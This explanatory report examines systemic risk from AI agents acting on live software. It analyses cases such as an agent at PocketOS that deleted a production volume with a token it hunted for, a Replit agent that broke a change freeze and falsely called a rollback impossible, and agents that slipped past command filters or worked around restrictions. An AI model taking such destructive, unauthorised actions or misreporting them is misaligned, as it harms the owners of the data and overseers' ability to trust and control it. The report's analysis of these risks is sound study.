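# Cascading systemic risk from autonomous software actions

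## Production systems, software agents and systemic risk

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, such as by running commands or changing a database, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. Companies now let agents work on live software with little or no human review, and some agents have deleted data or taken services down. Cascading systemic risk from autonomous software actions is the possibility that damage from one such action spreads through cloud platforms, shared code, infrastructure and payment systems and destabilizes society as a whole. Researchers and security practitioners described versions of this concern in 2025. Assessing the risk requires some knowledge of how companies run their software, what agents can do there, and how failures spread.

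### A booking service and its parts

Take a five-person company that runs an online booking service for physiotherapy clinics. Patients pick a time on a web page, and receptionists open the same service each morning to see who is coming.

Nearly everything of value in a production system sits in a database, an organised store of records that programs read and change by command. The records are kept in tables, such as one for appointments and another for payments. A short command can affect one record or every record in a table. In SQL, the most common database language, a command to delete one cancelled appointment ends with a condition that identifies that appointment. Without the condition, the command deletes every appointment in the table.

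A backup is a copy of the database at a particular moment. If the company makes its copy at two each morning and loses the original at five in the afternoon, a perfect restoration still leaves fifteen hours of bookings missing. The company also has to keep the copy where the accident can't reach it. Many companies keep a replica, a second live copy that takes over when a machine breaks, but it is usually no help against a mistaken deletion because it repeats the deletion within moments. An action is irreversible when the company can't undo its effect with the copies, tools and time available, so a deletion that one company can reverse with some inconvenience can be irreversible at another.

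The booking company rents all its servers from a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, whose data centres run software for many customers. One part of the provider's platform handles the patients' requests. A separate part, the control plane, creates, changes and removes the rented machines and databases.

Programs communicate through application programming interface (API) calls, which are requests in a fixed format. The booking service makes an API call to a payment firm to charge a patient £40. An engineer's script can make an API call to the control plane to delete the whole database, and the call may take effect without the "are you sure?" prompt that a person would see on screen.

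Each call carries a credential, such as a password, key or other long string of characters, that proves the caller has permission. The receiving program can check the credential but not the reason for the call. Engineers therefore talk about blast radius, meaning everything that one action or one set of permissions can damage. A credential that can only read tomorrow's appointments has a small blast radius, but one that can administer the entire cloud account could damage the whole company, including the backups if they are in the same account.

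The production system is the live software and data that real users depend on. Before engineers change the service, they try the change in a test environment, a copy filled with invented patients, where a wiped table takes only a few minutes to restore. They deliberately make the two look almost the same from the inside, because a trial on something different would prove little. Often only an address and a credential keep them apart. If someone leaves a production credential in a file that the test environment can read, a program working on the invented patients' records can reach the records of real patients.

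### What agents may do there

An agent can do whatever its credentials permit, which can include running commands, writing and installing code, changing databases, and creating or removing cloud resources. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add that agents start transactions, make payments and recruit other AI systems as assistants. They call an AI fully autonomous when it makes decisions and carries them out without human approval.

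Their most useful distinction is between the goal, which the user sets, and the means, which the user leaves to the agent. Suppose the owner of the booking service tells an agent to cut the cloud bill. The agent might move the service to cheaper machines. It might also delete a storage volume that looks unused but holds the backups, which is something nobody requested or prohibited. Agents do make destructive mistakes in production, as one did at the software company PocketOS. A company can require a person to approve each step, though Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that the person will at some point start approving steps without judging them.

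How often a person checks on an agent depends partly on how long a task the agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each test task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, Faisal (2026) writes that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a figure he takes from the news site The Information. The length of those tasks is doubling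 about every 3.6 months.

That figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent can make several days' worth of human changes to a system in far less time. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time is also unreliable, and a failure that would be harmless in a test can leave the booking database half changed in production.

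The length of the time horizons is also disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long for real tasks at an 80% success rate. The test tasks are tidier than real work, which probably does make the models look more capable than they are.

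Models are weaker still at judgement. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff found none good enough, although the newest system came close. Designing an evaluation is very different from deciding whether a storage volume is safe to delete, but neither task has an automatic check.

The danger of a single action depends less on an agent's time horizon than one might expect, because deleting a database table takes one command and little skill. Longer horizons matter because they give owners a reason to assign agents bigger jobs, with wider permissions and more steps between human checks.

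### Systemic risk, cascades and common shocks

If the booking service permanently loses its data, that is a disaster for five people and a bad month for some clinics, but it is not a systemic risk. The term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), written at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, applies it to AI and defines a risk as systemic if a misbehaving system could affect a large part of a society by harming its values, assets or goods. The definition concerns the extent of the consequences, and such an event may well be improbable. The paper also includes slow erosion, such as social media's effect on polarisation. The worry about agents in production systems is sudden harm, and the paper's example is a mistake in an AI-run power grid that blacks out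 a country.

Harm can reach that size in two ways. One is a cascade, in which one failed part causes the next to fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example, an experiment by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million agents. A single doctored image made one agent drop its safeguards and pass the same instructions to other agents in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for example, it passes a million after 20 steps, and compromising a network twice as large takes only one more step.

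A common shock is one event that hits many systems at once because they share a component, so it doesn't have to spread from one system to the next. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar underlying models to power many of the world's agents. A flaw in one of those models would then be present in every agent built on it, including agents that had never exchanged a message.

The right remedy depends on whether a failure is a cascade or a common shock. Cutting the connections between agents stops the doctored image from spreading but does not address a flaw in a shared model. For that, Hammond and colleagues propose using a greater variety of models and releasing updates gradually. Outages can also be mistaken for cascades. When ten thousand companies go offline in the same hour, the reason may be only that they all rent from the same provider. Large failures can combine the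 two, with a common shock setting off cascades from the systems it hits.

### Who raised the concern

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 paper by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that risks arise from how a network changes when AI systems replace people in it. The network can grow larger because software is easy to copy, interactions speed up because the copies act quickly, and connections become denser because each copy can deal with many kinds of counterpart. A system that passes every test in isolation may therefore still contribute to serious harm once it is connected.

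The evidence Hammond and colleagues give is weaker than their argument. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This shows errors accumulating along a chain, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the experiment tested text rather than a running service. Their examples of whole networks failing, which include blackouts and flash crashes in financial markets, did not involve AI agents.

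*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, opens with an invented disaster in July 2028 that kills hundreds of people. A minor bug takes down a large internet provider. Agents at many companies respond by starting servers at rival cloud providers, whose own agents mistake the surge of requests for an attack and lock customers out. Companies fall back on servers in their own buildings, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars stop in the road and block ambulances, while millions of small investors' trading agents react to one another's trades in the stock market.

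The essay states that this scenario is fiction and that experts could quibble with the details. The electricity step looks especially doubtful, because moving work between buildings need not raise total demand by much, and the essay gives no figure. An ordinary bug starts the disaster, and the agents spread it while each does what its owner intended. In the scenario, the world recovers after a shutdown of all markets and a great effort by IT teams.

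In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "cascading failures" in its top ten risks for agentic applications, a list drawn up with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The security company Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) summarises the entry as the risk that a single error or false signal in one agent can spread through interlinked agents and amplify the damage. The listing is good evidence that practitioners take the problem seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how far such a failure could spread beyond the organisations whose agents are linked, which any claim about society depends on.

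### The argument as a chain

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has six links.

1. Harmful action. An agent with production credentials deletes, changes or switches off something that people depend on.
2. Local damage. No safeguard stops the action, and the owner cannot quickly undo it. The clinics open in the morning to an empty calendar.
3. Spread within a platform. The trouble reaches other customers of the same cloud provider.
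4. Spread between organisations. Companies elsewhere fail too, because they use the same code or rely on a supplier that has gone down.
5. Loss of essential services. The failures reach critical infrastructure, the services whose loss quickly endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, health care, transport, communications and payments.
6. Failure to recover. Repair falls behind new damage, and society does not return to its former state without outside help. Whether any software failure could have so lasting an effect is in dispute.

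Each link needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next. In the booking service example, an agent that wipes one company's database would normally leave other customers unaffected, because cloud providers build their platforms to isolate customers from one another. For the damage to spread within the platform, some further condition must hold. For example, the provider itself might run the agent and give it credentials for the control plane, or the failure might overload a component that many customers share.

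If *p*₂ is the chance that a harmful action causes lasting local damage, *p*₃ the chance that such damage then spreads within the platform, and so on up to *p*₆, then the chance that one harmful action goes through every stage is *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆. With an illustrative value of one in ten for each, the product is one in 100,000, so a million harmful actions a year would still produce about ten that go through every stage. The total risk therefore depends on the number of agents at work as well as on how likely each stage is to lead to the next, and people who agree about every individual incident can still disagree about the total.

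When the probabilities in the chain are multiplied, each one has to assume that every earlier step has already happened, because one cause can make several steps more likely. A provider's outage may take down its customers and also the tools that engineers would use for the repair, making recovery much less likely than on an ordinary day. Figures from separate, milder incidents would then make the product too small. The chain can also start partway along, as in the essay's invented disaster, where agents matter only for the spread.

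Direct evidence about agents mainly covers their harmful actions and the local damage. Engineers have learned how faults spread between systems from large outages, most of which AI agents did not cause. Those outages can show that a failure can spread from one organisation to another, but not how often an agent would cause this.

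## How an agent deletes data or breaks a live service

The best-documented deletion by an agent happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. PocketOS rented its storage from the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the provider's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Although each company had reason to blame the other, the two accounts agree on most of the technical steps.

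### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, running in the code editor Cursor. It was working on a routine task in the test environment when it encountered a credential that did not match the one the system required.

An engineer with this problem would normally ask a colleague which credential was right. The agent instead decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the rented disk that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a credential for the deletion, so it searched for one and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task.

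PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including the power to delete production volumes. Crane wrote that Railway never warned him of this and that every Railway token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab, however, points out that Railway also issues tokens limited to one workspace or one project. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

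The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether a volume belongs to the test environment or to production. This one held the production database. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, during which the owner could have cancelled it. The agent had used an older API route without that delay, so the volume was deleted immediately. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

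The deletion also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored a customer's volume backups on the volume itself. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. Such backups can restore yesterday's version of a corrupted table, but they don't help when the whole volume is deleted. The newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession", which news coverage emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model answering such a question generates new text about a record of events, and that text may not match whatever led to the choice. The rules are more informative. The one the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code,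 unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, though the rule's purpose clearly covered it. Crane concluded that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the token system and the API must enforce the rules.

### What PocketOS got back

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping its customers rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, the payment firm. Rental firms that had signed up within the last three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. When one system is restored to an earlier date, its records no longer match those in other systems that have changed since then. The same problem would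 arise on a larger scale if many companies restored old copies at once.

Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but the people involved contradict this. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), a report for ABC News, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Cooper told ABC the same. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". The claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so, but Crane had publicly attacked the company the day before his announcement and had little reason to cover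 for it. The claim of permanent loss probably comes from his first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

Railway recovered the data from "disaster backups", copies it keeps at another site in case a data centre fails. PocketOS evidently did not know it could count on them. In a support thread, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a Railway employee told another customer that, apart from the 48-hour window, the company kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. Perhaps the disaster copies exist for Railway's own emergencies and support staff don't offer them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The restoration itself then took half an hour, and most of the delay came from having to reach someone who knew about the copies and could use them. Until then, PocketOS had to treat the deletion as irreversible.

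### Replit and Kiro

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. He declared a freeze on all changes, but by his account on X, the agent ran a database command that wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results and panicked, an explanation that deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession.

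The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that was recoverable. At the time, Replit did not separate development and production databases by default. The company added this separation afterwards.

A more contested case occurred in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Standard's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, to make certain changes. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", a remark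 The Stack also quotes.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Stack, Amazon explained that an engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

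In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its duration or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Both accounts can be true, since the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent chose it as the remedy. Amazon argues that the same error could occur with any developer tool or by hand. That is right as far as permissions go, but a person with the same role might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for production access, which guards against mistakes by both agents and engineers.

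### Cases from July to October 2026

These incidents have continued despite better models and wide publicity. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one at PocketOS, mistook a production database for a test one. The agent had unrestricted rights. The PocketOS agent also confused the two environments, but in this case backups restored only part of the data, so some of the loss was permanent.

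In September a developer alleged that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it before most of the files were gone.

A loss at a Swedish television production was more complete. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a reality competition's upcoming season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server, that the backup failed, and that the season could not air. These are press accounts of a recent event, and details may change. The case shows why the value of a deleted file depends on how hard it is to recreate.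 A season's edit takes months of skilled work to remake, unlike a program library, which can be downloaded again.

### The steps these cases share

The PocketOS, Replit and Kiro cases are the easiest to compare, because people close to them have described the circumstances.

| Step | PocketOS, April 2026 | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | A credential did not match | A query returned empty results | An issue that engineers had asked the tool to resolve |
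| Shortcut | Delete the storage volume | Run a database command during a freeze | Delete the environment and build it again |
| Excess permission | A token for web addresses could delete production data | The agent could reach the live database | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Delay before deletion | None on the API route | None | None reported |
| Backup | On the same volume, with a copy elsewhere that only the provider could use | Available, though the agent denied it | None reported |

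Until it meets the obstacle, the agent follows a path that the owner more or less foresaw. After that it improvises, and deleting something and starting again is a standard remedy in software work, often the right one in a test environment. Halamish and Tokarev interpret the pattern in their own collection of cases as agents putting task completion ahead of the organisation's security, and that interpretation fits these three cases.

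The last three rows concern the systems around the agent. At PocketOS, a token limited to web addresses would have stopped the deletion, a 48-hour delay would have made it harmless, and a backup in a separate account would have reduced it to a nuisance. The deletion did serious damage only because all three protections were missing, or seemed to be, at the same time. The three gaps had a common origin, which was that Railway had built its API for scripts that engineers wrote and tested in advance, and such scripts rarely search for other people's tokens.

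Some deletions involve no improvisation by the agent. Adversa AI, a security company, collected nine public cases from fourteen months and found that the agent was usually attempting a correct and routine task, such as clearing a cache, and that the damage came from how the computer interpreted the command. On many systems, for example, the tilde character (~) stands for the user's entire home folder, so a clean-up command with a misplaced tilde can delete everything in that folder. Adversa estimates that users had switched off the safety settings in perhaps half of its cases. In another case, the agent acknowledged an instruction to run nothing and then ran further commands.

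There is evidence that people start approving an agent's steps without judging them. *Study breakdown*, a summary of research on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes users who choose "allow always" because a session can bring hundreds of prompts. Users who keep reading the prompts may face a command of more than 300 characters whose effect they can't work out. The researchers also examined programs that connect a model to a computer, many of which block dangerous commands by matching their text. In 55 of the reports, an agent got past such a filter, for instance by joining commands together or doing the same thing in another programming language.

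Agents can also take a service down without deleting anything. Halamish and Tokarev describe an agent that was supposed to add details to a set of records but got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. The result was a $47,000 bill, but the same loop could have overloaded a smaller service.

### Faulty changes that pass review

In the cases so far, the agent acted directly on the live system. Much more often, an agent writes a change to a program, and the change reaches production through the normal process. Automated tests run first, then a colleague reviews and approves the change, and a deployment system copies it to the servers, usually a few at a time. Hours or weeks later, the service fails in a situation the tests did not cover, such as a customer with no surname or ten times the usual traffic.

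This can happen even when an agent has only appropriate permissions and follows its instructions, if the tests and the reviewer both miss a mistake. Agents may make this more likely. If the same agent writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can appear in both, and the tests will pass. Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them closely.

Engineers measure the result with the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a problem in production and need a repair. The number of failures is this rate times the number of deployments. Discussions of whether AI code is "as good as human code" tend to leave out the number of deployments. A team that deploys 100 changes a month with a 5% failure rate has five failures. If agents let the team deploy 200 changes of the same quality, it has ten. If the rate also rises to 7%, it has fourteen.

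The evidence that AI raises the rate itself is suggestive but not strong. DORA, a Google research group that surveys software teams every year, found in 2025 that teams using more AI delivered more software but had less stable releases. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and teams in a hurry may both adopt AI and break things. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the result, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in December 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI. Issues flagged in review have not reached production, so this figure overstates the difference in outages if reviewers do their job.

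In the most cited example, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours in March 2026, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report from the same month, describes a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a run of incidents. Amazon disputed the newspaper's reading, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, the company said, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

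If Amazon is right, this AI-related failure was unusual because a person carried out the harmful action. Job cuts may also explain the general trend. The Financial Times had earlier reported that engineers in several Amazon units were handling more urgent incidents each day and blamed the cuts. Having fewer engineers would lead to more mistakes and less thorough review even if nobody used AI. The Amazon outages are therefore weak evidence about AI-written code. Concern about the slower route rests more on the growing number of changes than on any proof that each one is worse.

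### How often agents cause damage

Nobody can reliably say how often agents delete data or break live services, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times agents have worked on production systems without incident. The published figures are counts of cases that became public.

The largest count comes from Cyera, which sells protection against such incidents. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and checked the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of them an AI system did harm without any outside attacker. They list 65 cases of deletion and 30 of disruption to services or physical systems. The disruption category is broad enough to include self-driving taxis that stopped in traffic. The published categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and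 Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference.

Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. The rise suggests that total damage grew, but it doesn't show that individual agents became more dangerous, because far more companies began using coding agents in those months and the press had learned to look for such stories. Halamish and Tokarev are surely right that many companies keep quiet about their own cases.

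*Study breakdown* covers files and not whole services, but it has the best information on whether people could repair the damage. Of its 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed damage and 49 a working demonstration of an attack. In the subset of these 207 cases where the outcome was clear, recovery was trivial in 31%, took effort in 29%, was only partial in 17% and was impossible in 23%. Most of the reports come from complaints on the code-hosting site GitHub, and people who recover their files quickly seldom file one, so the 40% with lasting loss is probably too high for agent accidents in general. About 42% of the damage fell outside the project the agent was working on, which suggests that a company can't tell from the task it assigned what an agent might damage.

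Developers also test their models before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, includes several tests of reckless behaviour, summarised in the guide *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. In one, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, set in Claude Code, the testers wrote the start of the model's response and let it continue. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18 to 25% of these runs. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, did so in 40 to 48%.

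These results suggest that models have improved, but that their behavior still depends heavily on the situation. A model that almost never starts a destructive action may still quite often continue one already under way. Neither percentage is a forecast for ordinary work, since testers choose situations that tempt the model. Anthropic's automated monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Even at a rate of 0.01%, ten million outputs would include a thousand cases, though most might do no harm.

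Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of test runs and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

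Four incidents in 481 million runs is about one in 120 million, but most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system. Anthropic had found the first three incidents in a narrower set of roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The second rate is the better guide to what happens when a model instructed to attack systems has a connection it should not have. Neither rate applies to an agent tidying a company's database. The gap between them shows how much a rate can understate the risk when its denominator includes runs in which nothing could go wrong.

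A month later, Anthropic reported milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and none of these actions is comparable to the loss of a production database. But the workarounds resemble the first half of the PocketOS case, in which an agent met a barrier and tried to get around it.

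On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used an online tip form to send Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. It was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as assigned. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

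## Why a cloud outage can outlast its cause

In most of the agent incidents, the damage stayed with one company and its customers. In the third link of the chain, a failure spreads within a cloud platform, and the best-documented recent example is the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. The fault lay in conventional automation, which followed fixed rules written by engineers, and no AI agent was involved. Engineers corrected the original fault in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, for reasons that would apply equally to a fault caused by an agent.

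### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Programs reach it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. These addresses change often as AWS adds machines and removes broken ones, so two programs keep DNS current. The Planner regularly writes a new plan for where traffic should go, and the Enactor copies the newest plan into DNS. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres so updates continue if one copy fails.

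AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to an unlucky overlap between two of these copies. One was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, but that check was long out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for Northern Virginia. Meanwhile, another copy had applied a much newer plan everywhere and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in use.

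At 11:48 PM Pacific time, DynamoDB's address record became empty. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. The fault was a race condition, meaning one that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The clean-up step evidently did not check whether the plan was in use, much as Railway's API did not check whether PocketOS still needed its storage volume.

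### Twelve more hours

By 12:38 AM engineers had found the empty record, but they first had to restore some of the internal tools they needed to fix it. This was a small version of the problem grid operators face in a black start. They restored the address at 2:25 AM. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 AM, as their computers' stored copies of the old record expired. Until then, customers could not open support cases either.

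Most of the remaining delay began in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 tracks its physical servers through leases, which are registrations with a time limit. A lease manager program checks in with each server every few minutes, and EC2 won't place a new virtual machine on a server whose lease has expired. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases across the region gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines already running continued normally, but customers could not start new ones.

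At 2:25 AM the lease managers began renewing all the expired leases at once. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failed renewal went back into the queue. The managers were fully occupied but made no progress, which AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies cautiously to avoid causing further trouble. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting selected lease managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server in the region had a lease again.

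New virtual machines could now start, but each also needs network settings before it can communicate. The program that distributes those settings had hours of delayed changes to process, and from 6:21 AM it fell behind. Customers got machines that ran but could not connect to anything. Engineers cleared the backlog by 10:36 AM.

AWS was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, which disrupted its load balancers. A load balancer spreads incoming requests over many machines, and an automatic health check takes a machine out of use if it stops responding. The new machines' health checks alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing working machines and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks themselves, and the delays triggered a safeguard that automatically shifts traffic away from whole groups of data centres. The shift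 left some applications with too little capacity for their users and caused connection errors, which stopped when engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 AM.

Engineers then had to remove the limits they had placed on new requests, which they did gradually between 11:23 AM and 1:50 PM. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 PM, 11 hours and 55 minutes after it restored the address.

### Failures that sustain themselves

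The lease collapse fits a pattern that Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the event has passed. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) restates this definition using three states. A stable system has a load low enough that it recovers from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system works normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable state, where it completes very little useful work until someone intervenes.

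Companies run their systems in the vulnerable state all the time because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If its owner adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, the pair can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, all 3,000 requests go to a database built for 300. The database times out on nearly all of them, so it can't supply the answers that would refill the cache.

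In the October outage, the trigger for the lease collapse ended at 2:25 AM, but the overload continued until engineers reduced the workload and emptied the queues. The later network backlog looks more like an ordinary queue because it kept moving, though it was long.

### A retry storm in numbers

The most common metastable failure is the retry storm. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. It answers them in the order they arrive. If a caller gets no answer within five seconds, it resends the request once before giving up.

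A fault cuts a service's capacity to 600 requests per second while 700 are arriving, so a queue forms. After 20 seconds the queue holds 2,000 requests, and a new request waits a little over three seconds. If engineers restore full capacity then, the service clears the queue in about seven seconds and few users notice.

After 30 seconds the queue holds 3,000 requests and the wait reaches five seconds. From then on, callers give up before their answers arrive and send their requests again. The load rises to 1,400 requests a second, of which 700 are new and 700 are repeats. The service also keeps processing the first attempts, although nobody is waiting for those answers any more.

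Suppose full capacity returns after one minute. By then the queue holds about 23,500 requests, and it keeps growing because 1,400 requests arrive each second at a service that can answer 1,000. The original fault is gone and every machine is working at full speed, but nearly every answer comes too late to use.

| Change made once capacity is back at 1,000 | Requests arriving per second | Effect on the queue |
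|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | Grows by 400 a second |
| Turn away 100 new requests a second | 1,200 | Grows by 200 a second |
| Turn away 300 new requests a second | 800 | Shrinks by 200 a second |
| Switch off retries | 700 | Shrinks by 300 a second |
| Add machines, for a capacity of 1,500 | 1,400 | Shrinks by 100 a second |

These figures assume that callers who are turned away don't try again. Turning away 300 requests a second shortens the queue enough within about a minute and a half for answers to arrive in time, and the retries then stop. Turning away only 100 a second doesn't break the loop and leaves 100 more callers a second without an answer. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers who don't understand the loop can't tell how far to cut the load, which makes recovery slow. Emptying the queue with a restart would also work here. Callers whose requests were lost would resend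 them over the next five seconds, but that would add only about 2,000 requests to the queue, few enough to answer in time.

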